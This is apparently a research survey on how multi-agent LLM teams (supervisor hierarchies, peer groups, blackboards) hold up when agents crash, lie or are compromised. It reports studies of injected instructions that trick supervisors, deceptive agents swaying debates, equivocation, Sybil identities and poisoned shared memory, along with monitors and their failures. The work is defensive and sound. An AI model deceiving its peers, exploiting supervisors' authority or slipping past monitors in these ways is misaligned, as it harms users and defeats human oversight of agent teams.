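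An attacker can exploit the supervisor by deceiving it, without controlling it. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, planted instructions in material that a team of six agents read while analysing financial documents. More than half of their 14 kinds of attack targeted the supervisor. Attempts to change which agent received a job succeeded 32% of the time, attempts to corrupt the combined result 28%, and attempts to stop the supervisor from ending a compromised run 24%. These are the highest rates among the three models tested, which included GPT-4o and are now old, so current models may do better. But Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Show-Up Attack*, found that malicious subagents can still get current supervisors to involve them in tasks beyond their assigned scope.

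Supervisors can also fail without an attacker. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) traces failures in four kinds of agent system and attributes them mainly to supervisors losing track of the overall plan, rather than to a lack of suitable tools. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes another failure, in which a supervisor learns during training to send almost every job to one worker that is slightly better than the rest. The supervisor then loses the answers from other workers that it would need to notice the favored worker's mistakes.

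### Authority at the centre

*OMNI-LEAK* (2026), a study of data leaks, points out that only the supervisor in a hierarchy can see the whole system, so a compromised worker lacks the context to do much damage. But the supervisor can also give orders, so a worker without permission to publish the update may still get it published by convincing a supervisor that has permission.

Security researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem. A program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none, because the program can't keep track of whose authority applies to which request. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Hardy, who wrote of a program that "serves two masters". An agent serves its user, but it may also follow instructions in a document it has just read.

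*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks a supervisor to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The supervisor passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user gave the supervisor only read access. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the bank's software accepts the payment. The agent and the software both work as designed, but neither can tell that the user never authorised the payment.

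A supervisor's authority can also change what workers write. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compares a manager that can reject a report and demand a revision with one that can only comment. Reports written under the manager that could reject them were equally long but contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". The first drafts did not differ measurably, so the change came from the revisions. In the release example, a clear warning that the update deletes files could become a remark that it may affect some of them.

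Developers can limit the damage by separating the power to decide from the power to act. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) lets a language model plan the work, but fixed programs control important actions and check each request, so the model doesn't have to be trustworthy. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, lets an agent grant permissions to the agents below it but never to itself. It can also be set up so that the agent that builds a program can't run it, and another agent may run only the exact version named in the approval.

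The release team could have a small publishing program that publishes an update only if the test program and the security scanner have both signed that exact version. A malicious supervisor could then delay a release, but couldn't publish a version that had failed either check. *Bounded Agents* (2026) suggests testing such a design by assuming that an attacker has fully taken over any one party, including the supervisor. If any single party could then publish the update alone, the permissions are too concentrated. The publishing program itself fails this test, so it has to be simple enough for people to check thoroughly.

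Separate permissions limit what each agent can do, but they don't stop agents from acting on false messages. When Paul and Nandy gave each agent access only to the tools its role required, this blocked every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. The success rate of attacks on the supervisor's coordination fell from 28% to 16%, but the rate for attacks through messages between agents stayed at 31%. For example, a test agent that has permission only to run tests can still report false results. The separation also adds overhead, and the worked example in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* takes 27 exchanges to answer one question.

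### Supervisors below supervisors

Large hierarchies have mid-level supervisors, each in charge of its own branch. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a system for research tasks, every subtask at the bottom of the plan has its own orchestrator, which assigns workers, merges their reports and decides when to stop. If an orchestrator crashes, only its own branch halts at first, but one that lies can misrepresent the work of every agent below it.

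Suppose the seven release agents form a tree with one supervisor, two managers and two workers under each manager. One lying manager then controls half of the evidence that reaches the supervisor. The supervisor may receive one report for the release and one against, with no way to tell which is false.

Adding more branches lets the supervisor take a vote, but adding layers makes the vote easier to corrupt. Suppose nine workers are split evenly among three managers, each manager reports the majority view of its workers, and the supervisor follows the majority of managers. An attacker would need to control five workers to force the result of a direct vote, but only four in this hierarchy, two under each of two managers. Two lying managers can also force the result when all nine workers are honest.

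Layers also remove detail, because the top supervisor sees summaries of summaries. *HTN-Orchestrate* partly addresses this by having each orchestrator return references to its evidence with its summary, and mark whether it has resolved the question. A lying manager could still choose which references to include. If the workers store their signed reports where the top supervisor can read them directly, the supervisor can check a misleading summary against them and see what the manager left out.

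## What happens in a peer-to-peer group with a faulty or malicious member?

In a peer-to-peer group, no single agent holds the plan or the only copy of the results. If one of the seven release agents crashes, the other six can still read the update, exchange verdicts and vote. With a quorum of five, the group can still decide when two agents are absent, but if all seven must agree, one crashed agent can block the release indefinitely.

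The group loses whatever only the crashed agent knew. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) gave agents private facts about a staffing problem and had them exchange estimates, using six models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families. When membership stayed the same, 43 of 48 groups finished close to the right answer and to one another. When a member left without notice, 41 of 48 groups still succeeded if it had explained its estimates, but 20 of 48 did if it had sent only numbers. Gao ran each combination of model and problem only once, but the gap between 41 and 20 is large. An agent that finds a fault in the update should therefore tell the others immediately instead of saving it for a final report.

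### Groups that never decide

Equals have to agree on an answer and also on when to stop. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether language models can do this in a very simple game. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group has to settle on one number. No agent has any reason to prefer one number to another. Each round works as follows:

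1. Every agent sends all the others a number and a short justification.
2. Every agent reads these messages and votes to stop or continue.
3. If at least two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, the game ends. If not, another round begins, up to a limit of 50.

A run ends in *valid consensus* if every honest agent holds the same number and at least one honest agent started with that number. If the group stops without meeting these conditions, the consensus is invalid. If time runs out, there is no consensus.

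In 600 runs, all the agents were honest. They worked in groups of 4, 8 or 16 and used either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, both fairly small models.

| Runs without Byzantine agents | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, with a warning about possible Byzantine agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, without the warning | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
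| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |

Timeouts were the main problem. An ordinary program could solve this version of the game after one exchange of messages, because every agent receives the same numbers and could pick the smallest. The models shared no such rule, so each had to predict what the others would do next.

Removing the warning also halved the time Qwen3-14B needed to converge. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that merely mentioning possible traitors makes agreement harder, but the prompt without the warning also included a statement that every member was honest and cooperative. The 16-point difference therefore reflects both changes, and the effect of the warning alone may be smaller.

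El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, found a similar effect in a game where four agents do best if they all cooperate. In some runs, each agent could see messages from only two of the other three. All four cooperated in 5% of rounds when they knew about this restriction and in 100% when they didn't. This comparison is also imperfect, because the prompt that left out the restriction left out the number of players too. Both experiments suggest that a release team should be careful about filling its agents' prompts with security warnings, because the warnings may keep the team from reaching decisions even when no member is malicious.

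### How a few members can block a vote

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones on Qwen3-14B and ran each setup 25 times. Even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced the rate of valid consensus. Invalid consensus remained rare, so the Byzantine agents mostly prevented a decision instead of corrupting it, which damaged liveness much more than safety.

The voting rule partly explains this, because its two-thirds threshold is based on all agents, including the Byzantine ones. The table shows how many honest votes the group needs if the Byzantine agents never vote to stop. The last column assumes that the honest agents have already agreed on a number and that each independently has a 90% chance of voting to stop.

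| Byzantine agents | All agents | Votes needed | Honest votes needed | Chance of stopping in a given round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 6 of 8 | 96% |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 | 81% |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 8 of 8 | 43% |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 8 of 8 | 43% |

With four Byzantine agents, all eight honest ones must vote to stop in the same round, so a single hesitant agent keeps the game going. Twelve agents are also one short of the 13 that classical theory requires to tolerate four Byzantine ones. But the need for a unanimous honest vote can't by itself explain 50 rounds of failure, because with a 43% chance of success per round, the group would need only two or three attempts on average. Either the honest agents never settled on one number, or the same agents kept doubting that they had.

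The prompt may have encouraged such doubts. One of its rules for honest agents required *all* agents to propose the same value to win, but another passage required this only of the honest ones. An agent that followed the stricter wording would never vote to stop while a Byzantine agent proposed a different value.

The finding that Byzantine agents rarely corrupt decisions also depends on the set-up. Berdoz and colleagues told the Byzantine agents to prevent agreement, let them win if time ran out, advised them that voting to continue was usually best, and gave them no particular wrong number to promote. An attacker who wants the release team to ship a harmful update might instead vote to stop as early as possible. With four Byzantine agents out of twelve, four hasty votes from honest agents would be enough to end the game.

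### Are stronger models better at agreeing?

Qwen3-14B is a small model by current standards, and later results vary widely between models. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), honest agents had to resolve conflicts over who should pursue which goal. With five of the seven models tested, agents agreed in the first round on more than 90% of conflicts, but with two Llama models they agreed on only 70.7% and 60.6%. Most of these conflicts involved just two agents, which makes agreement easier than in a group of eight or sixteen.

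Gao's experiments used much stronger models, again with honest members only. On a task that required agents to combine separate facts, 220 of 240 groups that shared explanations reached an accurate answer with little disagreement. On a harder task, which included a duplicate contract and a cancelled one, only 92 of 240 groups did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in all 40 of its runs on the harder task, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 5 of 40. In 72 of the 240 runs, the median estimate was right but the members still disagreed. Gao had not asked them to agree, so this is a less direct test than the number game, but it shows that exchanging good arguments does not necessarily make capable models converge.

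Malicious members still disrupt agreement in newer tests of the number game. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, put one malicious agent among three honest ones running Qwen3.5-9B, with ten rounds to agree. The honest agents reached consensus in 45.8% of runs without an attacker, 30.4% with a member that announced random numbers, and 14.0% with an attacker trained for the task. The trained attacker had no effect on groups running Gemma-3-12B, so resistance doesn't depend on size alone. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found that agents on a small Llama model also failed to agree in cases where agreement is theoretically possible, although filtering out extreme values restored agreement.

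El Mir and colleagues included a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in some of their groups with a Byzantine member, which promised to cooperate in every round and never did. Full cooperation was impossible because the game required all four players to cooperate. Any rule that requires unanimity lets one member block the group, however capable the other models are. The other three players made the cooperative choice 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped cooperating permanently in all 17 of its four-player trials, which was sensible because cooperation could not succeed. Qwen2.5-72B usually kept trying and earned less as a result.

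### A confident liar in a debate

Unlike the number game, the release decision has a right answer. Researchers often study this kind of decision through *debate*, in which several agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and arguments, revise their own over several rounds and then take a majority vote. A lying agent has only one vote, but it may persuade other agents to vote for its answer.

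*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early test, gave one of three agents a wrong answer to defend on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. With GPT-3.5, the accuracy of the majority vote fell by 20 to 30 percentage points between the first round and the last, and the other agents increasingly adopted the wrong answer. GPT-4o largely resisted. Its accuracy changed by between −6 and +9 points, and its agreement with the agent defending the wrong answer declined. Adding more agents or more rounds gave little protection.

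Newer experiments show that the attacker's skill matters too, so GPT-4o's results don't mean that better models have solved the problem. Ju and colleagues ran debates between three honest agents on Qwen3.5-9B and one malicious agent on a smaller model. Without an attacker, the honest agents answered 68.9% of difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. The strongest earlier attack they tested reduced this to 42.8%, and their own reduced it to 25.4%. Only the honest agents' answers counted in the final vote, so the attacker could lower accuracy only by persuading them.

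A language model that read the transcripts correctly named the attacker in 13.0% of these debates. It also accused an agent in 20.5% of debates that had no attacker, so a release team could hardly act on its accusations.

Training the honest agents to keep their original answers under this kind of attack worked much better. After training, their accuracy was 68.8% with the attacker and 71.3% without it. They also resisted the strongest earlier attack, which they hadn't trained on. But Ju and colleagues did not let the attacker adapt to the trained agents, as a real one probably would.

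Adding a different model to the group can help or harm it, depending on whether the agent using that model is honest. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) replaced one of three Llama-3.1-70B agents with a gpt-oss-120b agent.

| Members, on hard mathematics problems | Honest agents' final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three honest Llama agents | 42% |
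| Two honest Llama agents and an honest gpt-oss agent | 71% |
| Two honest Llama agents and a lying gpt-oss agent | 22% |

An honest agent running a different model also helped when the group already contained a liar. Nilayam and colleagues tested groups of two honest Llama agents and a lying one. On problems that both honest agents had initially solved correctly, at least one of them ended up wrong 30.8% of the time. Replacing one honest Llama agent with an honest gpt-oss agent cut this to 6.1%. They conclude that diversity can be a defence, but the gpt-oss agent was now one of the two honest agents being measured, and it may simply be better at mathematics and harder to mislead. The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from using a different model or a better one.

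Agreement is therefore a poor sign that a group is right. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that groups running on some small models (up to 9 billion parameters) confidently agreed on false claims. The release team could get seven matching verdicts either because the update is safe or because one agent persuaded the others.

### One deceiver in a mixture of models

Mixture of Agents is a design that lies between a peer group and a pipeline. Several models answer a question, a second layer reads those answers and writes new ones, and a final model, the aggregator, combines them. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested a mixture with three agents in each of the first two layers and one aggregator.

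One deceptive agent cancelled the benefit of using several models. On general questions, the mixture's answers beat a reference model's 49.2% of the time when all the agents were honest, and 37.9% of the time when one was deceptive. On questions about long texts, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3%, close to the 37.9% that the aggregator's model achieved alone.

The second result is a worst case that Wolf and colleagues chose from several arrangements. Each honest agent saw only part of the text, and the aggregator saw none of it. The deceiver, in the second layer, ignored what the first layer had written and argued directly against the right answer. The aggregator could not check this argument, like a supervisor that relies entirely on its workers' reports. Larger aggregators were more robust, but deception still reduced their accuracy. Defences that compared the agents' answers recovered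 most of the lost performance.

### Vote first, then talk

A liar does less damage if the agents vote before they hear from it. Suppose that six honest reviewers each have an 80% chance of judging the update correctly, that their errors are independent, and that the seventh always votes for the wrong verdict. If they vote without discussion, the majority is right about 90% of the time, compared with 97% if all seven are honest. That drop of seven percentage points is far smaller than the drop in the debates that Ju and colleagues ran.

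The disadvantage of exchanging only numbers is that agents can't combine what they know. In Gao's fact-sharing task, 8 of 240 groups reached an accurate answer with little disagreement when agents exchanged only numbers, compared with 220 when they exchanged explanations. But a lying agent can also use explanations to argue for a false answer.

If all seven release agents have read the same code and test logs, they have little to gain from discussion and can record their verdicts before any takes place. If each has examined something different, they need to talk, but they could limit the discussion to evidence the others can check, such as a test anyone can rerun, and give no weight to an agent's confidence or eloquence.

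### Different stories for different members

In all of these debates, every agent read the same message from the liar. Berdoz and colleagues explicitly banned equivocation, where a liar tells different agents different things. But equivocation is a particular danger in a peer-to-peer group, where each pair of agents can talk privately.

Like the lying leader in the Raft example, a malicious seventh reviewer could split the team by telling three members that it votes to ship and the other three that it votes to hold. In a vote among equals, this works only if the six honest reviewers are already evenly divided. The liar has more freedom before the vote, when it could tell the agent that read the code that the tests were clean, and tell the agent that ran the tests that the code review had found nothing. Each might then approve the update based on evidence that doesn't exist. Signed messages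 would expose the liar only if the honest agents compared them.

Test results for "Byzantine agents" don't necessarily cover this kind of behaviour. In *TAMAS*, a set of security tests for agent teams, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) use the term for an agent that produces inconsistent or nonsensical output. They point out that such an agent is easier to detect than a persuasive one. It is also much less dangerous than one that sends each member a different plausible lie.

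### One attacker with many identities

A limit on the number of malicious agents is useful only if an attacker can't create more of them. In a closed group, an administrator decides which agents belong. If membership is open, one attacker can join under many names, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. This is easy with language-model agents, because one program can run many of them.

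Suppose that the release team has six honest agents and makes decisions by a two-thirds vote of all members. The attacker's power grows with the number of identities it controls:

| Attacker's identities | All members | Votes needed | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | Little, if at least five honest agents agree |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | Block every decision on which the honest agents are not unanimous |
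| 4 | 10 | 7 | Block every decision |
| 12 | 18 | 12 | Make any decision alone |

If the group decides by simple majority, an attacker with seven identities would outvote all six honest agents. False identities can also help the attacker in a debate, because several apparently independent members can repeat the same claim.

Classical Byzantine fault tolerance requires an upper limit on the number of traitors, but the actual number can vary below that limit. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* therefore overstates the problem when it argues that the theory doesn't apply to language-model agents, partly because the theory assumes a fixed, known number of traitors while attacks can spread from agent to agent. However, when agents can join the group freely, there is no basis for choosing the limit.

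The usual defense against forged identities is to give each approved agent a cryptographic key and ignore messages from everyone else. Public blockchains instead tie voting power to a scarce resource, such as computing power or money. A company's release team can easily keep a list of approved members, but whoever controls the list can add members to swing the vote. The experiments did not measure this risk, because Berdoz and colleagues ruled out forged identities and Gao assumed that the membership records were trustworthy.

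### Finding the bad member

Agents that see only their own conversations may struggle to identify a liar, so some researchers use a program that sees all of them. An earlier study, NetSafe, had examined how misinformation and bias spread through differently connected groups of agents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, built on this work with a detector that runs after every round:

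1. It builds a graph with a point for each agent and a line for each exchange of messages, and converts the text of the messages into numbers.
2. A *graph neural network*, a kind of AI model that combines information from connected points, estimates the probability that each agent is compromised.
3. The system cuts the outgoing links of suspected agents, so that they can no longer influence others in the next round.

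The table shows the share of agents that gave wrong answers or acted maliciously after three rounds of discussion. The agents were in groups with randomly chosen links, the closest arrangement to a peer-to-peer group in the main tests. In the misinformation attack, some agents deliberately spread false answers to general-knowledge questions. In the tool attack, agents received malicious instructions through their tools.

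| Model | Misinformation, no defence | Misinformation, G-Safeguard | Tool attack, no defence | Tool attack, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 8.5% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.8% | 20.3% | 26.2% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.4% | 15.4% | 65.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.3% | 23.3% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.7% | 5.1% | 50.0% | 26.7% |

The detector was very effective against misinformation, even though Wang and colleagues had trained it only on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents. They trained it on groups of eight, but it also worked in a group of 65, where it reduced the share of bad outcomes from 50.8% to 11.5%. Its results against tool attacks were much less consistent. Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse with the defence in all four structures they tested.

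G-Safeguard can act only after a round has ended, so the malicious agent always gets to send at least one message, which may be enough for the attack to succeed in a short debate. Its results may also depend on the simple groups used to test it. *ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on six widely used agent systems and found that defences developed in simplified environments often failed to transfer and sometimes made attacks more effective. Changing the agents' roles within the same structure could turn an attack that nearly always succeeded into one that mostly failed.

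Detectors can also accuse honest agents. Suppose a detector misjudges honest and malicious agents alike 20% of the time. In a release team with six honest members and one liar, it would miss the liar 20% of the time and silence an average of 1.2 honest agents per round. If only one reviewer has noticed that the update deletes files, its messages will differ from all the others, and the detector might mistake it for the attacker.

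The more basic objection is that an observer that can read every message brings back the central component that a peer-to-peer group was supposed to avoid. If the observer crashes, the agents can continue without protection. An attacker who takes control of it can read the whole discussion and cut off any agent that objects. Some of the experiments already depend on a central component. In the number game, a simulator delivers the messages, counts the votes and ends the game, and in Gao's tests a coordinator schedules the rounds.

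Lee and colleagues avoid a central observer by having each agent score and filter its neighbours' messages, but an agent that sees only its own messages can't tell when a neighbour has sent another agent a conflicting one. A central observer could issue warnings without cutting any links, but warnings alone hardly helped in Xie and colleagues' tests of claim tracking. A release team could instead run three observers under separate administrators and cut off an agent only if two of them agree. One corrupted observer then couldn't cut off a reviewer by itself, and the other two could still act if one crashed. However, all three could still read the unreleased code, and they would probably make the same mistakes if they ran the same detector.

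## What happens on a blackboard when an agent fails or writes falsehoods?

Agents on a blackboard communicate only through a shared workspace, so they don't depend on one another directly. If one of the release agents crashes, its entries stay on the board and another agent can take over its unfinished work. A false entry also stays on the board, where every other agent can read it. The whole team depends on the board, and usually on a control unit that chooses which agents act.

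### Hearsay-II

The design goes back to speech recognition. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980), in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, describe a program that answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and interpreted 90% of test sentences correctly. Its contributors were separate programs called *knowledge sources*. One split the sound into segments, another proposed syllables, and others proposed words or checked grammar. They worked in a cycle:

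1. A knowledge source posts a hypothesis, such as the guess that a stretch of sound contains the word "tell". A rating program gives it a credibility score.
2. A monitor notices the change and queues the knowledge sources that could use the new hypothesis.
3. A scheduler estimates how useful each waiting action would be and runs the most promising one.
4. The cycle repeats until a complete sentence has a high enough score or the system runs out of resources.

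The designers expected contributors to make mistakes. The program that first proposed words found only about 75% of the spoken words, and it ranked a correct word about 4.5th on average, against some 20 wrong candidates. The board kept competing hypotheses, and another program later suggested words that the first had missed. This works well for honest mistakes, because a wrong guess tends to fit badly with the rest of the sentence. It would work less well against a program that deliberately wrote falsehoods, since the rating program relied on information from the other knowledge sources.

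A scheduler can also do a lot of damage just by choosing badly which programs to run. In one experiment, Hearsay-II got 29% of words wrong when its scheduler picked the most promising action, and 48% when it ran the waiting programs without ranking them.

### One cycle with language models

In LbMAS, Han and Zhang replaced the knowledge sources with language-model agents and the scheduler with another language model. Suppose the code reviewer has posted that the update deletes no files, and the test agent has posted that some files disappeared during a test. The next cycle could go like this:

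1. The control unit picks the conflict-resolver, the cleaner and the decider.
2. The conflict-resolver spots the contradiction and names the two agents. They discuss it in a private part of the board, and each then posts a new entry for everyone.
3. The cleaner deletes the two original entries if it considers them redundant.
4. The decider gives a verdict, or the control unit starts another cycle, up to a limit of four in Han and Zhang's tests.

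The table shows what could go wrong with each role. These consequences follow from the design and are not experimental results.

| Role | If it stops | If it lies or makes serious mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Control unit | No agent acts | It never picks the critic, or picks the decider before the tests are finished |
| Critic | Errors stay on the board unchallenged | It pushes sound agents to change correct answers |
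| Conflict-resolver | Contradictory entries stay side by side | It ignores a real contradiction |
| Cleaner | Old entries fill the board | It deletes the warning about lost files |
| Decider | The agents settle the answer themselves after the last cycle | It ends the run with a false verdict |

A bad cleaner is especially dangerous because LbMAS agents have no memory of their own, so they can't recall an entry once the cleaner deletes it. Hearsay-II had a similar weakness. A rival system, HARPY, was more accurate, and Erman and colleagues suggest one reason was that it could keep weak candidates for longer, which made it less likely to discard the right one.

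The private discussion is another weak point. If the test agent is honest and the code reviewer is lying, the reviewer may persuade the test agent to drop its finding. The rest of the team would then see only the two new entries, which agree.

The decider is easier to do without. Across six sets of test questions, LbMAS averaged 81.68% when the decider gave the answer and 81.65% when the agents chose it together. A release team could therefore have its agents make the final decision together with almost no loss of accuracy, at least when none of them is faulty or malicious.

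### When a part crashes

If the test agent crashes, the control unit can give its job to another agent, which can start from the test results already on the board. The team loses only what the crashed agent hadn't posted.

A crashed control unit stops the team, but it should be easy to replace. In LbMAS, it chooses agents based on the task, the blackboard and the agents' descriptions, so a replacement needs little else. Some designs avoid the problem by letting agents decide when to contribute, according to *ARIADNE* (2026), a paper on a blackboard system for programming contests. But a malicious agent could then contribute as often as it chooses.

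If the board crashes, the agents lose their means of communication and their shared record. A backup restores only the entries copied before the crash.

### Stale, missing and rejected entries

A board can also mislead sound agents without any false entries. An agent may read the board and then spend several minutes writing its review. If the test agent posts a failure in the meantime, the review will be out of date when it appears. The system could prevent this by recording which version of the board each agent has read and asking the agent to reread it if a relevant entry has changed.

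Agents can also overwrite each other's work. If two agents copy the same list of open issues, each adds an issue and both save their versions, the second save erases the first agent's addition.

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked for such faults in their own shared-memory service, MemClaw. In a test of eight entries, the first search after each write found the new entry, with a median wait of 0.83 seconds. But agents searched the memory instead of reading all of it, and in another test, 3 of 120 searches never found the target entry because similar entries ranked higher. Two agents can therefore see different evidence even if the board treats them identically.

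MemClaw also had trouble with corrections. Margalit and colleagues wrote pairs of contradictory facts to the memory. When it accepted both, it correctly marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases. But it rejected 206 of the 400 entries as duplicates before checking them for contradictions. This was partly because the test entries were so alike, though the researchers couldn't tell how much. A duplicate filter could reject a correction and keep the mistake, because "the update deletes user files" and "the update deletes no user files" are nearly the same text.

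If the newest entry takes priority, a malicious agent that is allowed to write about the test results could replace a true report with a false one by posting later.

### What Terrarium found

In *Terrarium*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built a test environment around blackboards and used it for three tasks. Ten agents scheduled meetings, six chose outfits whose colours had to suit one another, and eight planned when homes should use electricity. Each agent had private information, and the team shared a goal with a measurable score. Agents could add entries to the boards but couldn't change old ones.

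The researchers attacked the meeting task, with all agents running on GPT-4.1-mini. Scores run from 0 for the worst possible schedule to 100 for the best.

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Average score of 81.8 |
| One malicious agent | 81.7 |
| An outsider corrupts communication once | 80.8 |
| An outsider corrupts communication twice | 80.6 |
| An outsider corrupts communication three times | 79.1 |
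| An agent asks another for private information | It gets accurate information every time |
| An attacker floods the agents with text | All 30 runs fail |

A drop of 0.1 points doesn't support the claim by Nakamura and colleagues that a single adversarial agent is enough to misalign the entire system. The standard deviation between runs was about nine points, and the researchers call the losses from the malicious agent and the corrupted communication "not significant". One likely reason for the small losses is that the honest agents still knew their own preferences and could schedule their own meetings sensibly. A release agent that relies on the board for its facts has less information of its own to use.

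The leak happened even though the agent was instructed to keep other agents' information private. An agent could also give away the same information in a direct conversation, so this weakness isn't specific to blackboards.

Flooding is a more typical blackboard problem. If every agent must read the whole board, one agent can fill it with more text than the others' models accept. Nakamura and colleagues found that flooding took far fewer resources than doing the task itself, and fewer still as more agents took part. Limiting how much each agent may post would help, as would using smaller boards for separate topics, which Terrarium also allows.

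### One entry for every reader

A persuasive false entry is harder to stop than a flood of entries. In Xie and colleagues' contagion model, a board that every agent reads in full spreads errors as easily as a fully linked peer-to-peer group. One false entry about the tests can reach all the other release agents at once.

A lying agent can't equivocate, or tell different agents different things, if the blackboard shows every agent the same entries and records who wrote each one. Private discussions between agents would make equivocation possible again.

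*On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) proves that ruling out equivocation doesn't by itself reduce the number of agents needed to withstand f traitors if there is no limit on message delays. Suppose A, B and C send messages directly, and a device stops each of them from sending conflicting versions of a message. A orders "hold", but its message to C is delayed. B, the traitor, tells C that A ordered "ship". B hasn't equivocated, because it has sent only one version of its message. C can't wait indefinitely for A, because A might have crashed after ordering B to ship, in which case C would have to ship too. So C ships while A holds.

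If A's orders carried a signature that anyone can check, C could resolve this by asking B for the signed order. Signatures aren't enough by themselves, because a traitorous A could sign one order for B and another for C, and both might act before they could compare them. Clement and colleagues showed that the two protections together reduce the number of agents required from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1.

| Protection, with no limit on message delays | Agents needed for f traitors | Traitors that seven agents can withstand |
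|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3f + 1 | 2 |
| No equivocation | 3f + 1 | 2 |
| Signatures anyone can check | 3f + 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2f + 1 | 3 |

An honest board does more than prevent equivocation, because it also lets C read A's entry directly instead of relying on B's account. It resembles a channel on which every message reaches everyone. *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* (Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen, 2012) notes that with such a channel, more than 2f agents are enough to reach agreement despite f traitors. The release team can therefore again tolerate three traitors instead of two.

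These numbers guarantee agreement, but the honest agents don't always get their way. If three of the seven might stay silent, the team can't wait for more than four votes before it decides. Three of those four could come from traitors, and the honest agents would then all accept the traitors' verdict. With a deadline that every honest agent can meet, all four honest votes count and outnumber the other three.

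The improvement also requires an honest board. If the board may be the traitor, Dolev's condition implies that the limit is still zero.

### False guidance that outlives its author

Many teams keep a shared memory from one task to the next. It works like a blackboard that is never erased, so a false entry can mislead a team after the agent that wrote it has left. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) tested this with groups of three agents that debated multiple-choice questions. Whenever a group answered correctly, the system saved the full discussion. Before each new question, it showed all three agents the three most similar saved discussions as examples of past success.

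One malicious agent helped the group answer earlier questions correctly while adding false guidance about a later one. The table shows how often the false guidance changed a correct answer to the later question into the wrong answer the agent was targeting. All agents ran on the small model gpt-5.4-nano.

| How the group received the false guidance | Difficult academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Medical questions (MedMCQA) |
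|---|---|---|---|
| The malicious agent stated it in the current debate | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| It was in the memory, and the malicious agent had left | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| It was in the memory, and the malicious agent pointed it out | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

Comparing 79.5% with 18.1% somewhat overstates the effect of memory, because the higher figure also includes the effect of the malicious agent's efforts in the second debate. A fairer comparison for memory alone is 60.2% with 18.1%, which is still a gap of 42 percentage points.

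Ahn and Chang attribute the gap to where the guidance appears to come from. In a debate, it is one agent's claim, which the other two can challenge, but when it is retrieved from memory, the system presents it as part of a successful discussion. That discussion succeeded on a different question, and its correct answer doesn't confirm everything the agents said while reaching it. In one medical case, an agent recognised that a drug was a problem for patients with heart disease, which pointed to the right answer, but it still followed the stored guidance.

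Agents resisted false guidance better when they could work out the answer themselves. When the guidance reached them, it determined the answer in 38.0% of the academic cases and more than 80% of the others. Release agents that can rerun a test should therefore be safer than those that have to trust an old report about it.

The effect also depends on how the memory works. With G-Memory, a system that organises past discussions and shows agents fewer of them, the highest rate fell to 39.5%. Under this system, stored guidance alone worked less often on the questions about misconceptions (13.9%) than a direct statement did (25.3%). Ahn and Chang ran each condition only once, with 100 later questions per subject, and the malicious agent knew in advance which question was coming. Such advance knowledge is more plausible in a release team, which asks much the same questions about every update.

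An auditing agent that reviewed the discussions afterwards lowered the 79.5% only to 45.8%, and the 79.1% for medical questions only to 67.2%. Cutting off the malicious agent may not help if its entries remain. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested G-Safeguard, the detector that cuts suspected agents' links, on teams with false entries in their memory. On one set of questions, G-Safeguard raised the success rate from 46.7% to 85.1% with a large Qwen model, but lowered it from 22.0% to 19.8% with the smaller Gemma 4 31B.

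### Signatures, permissions and sources

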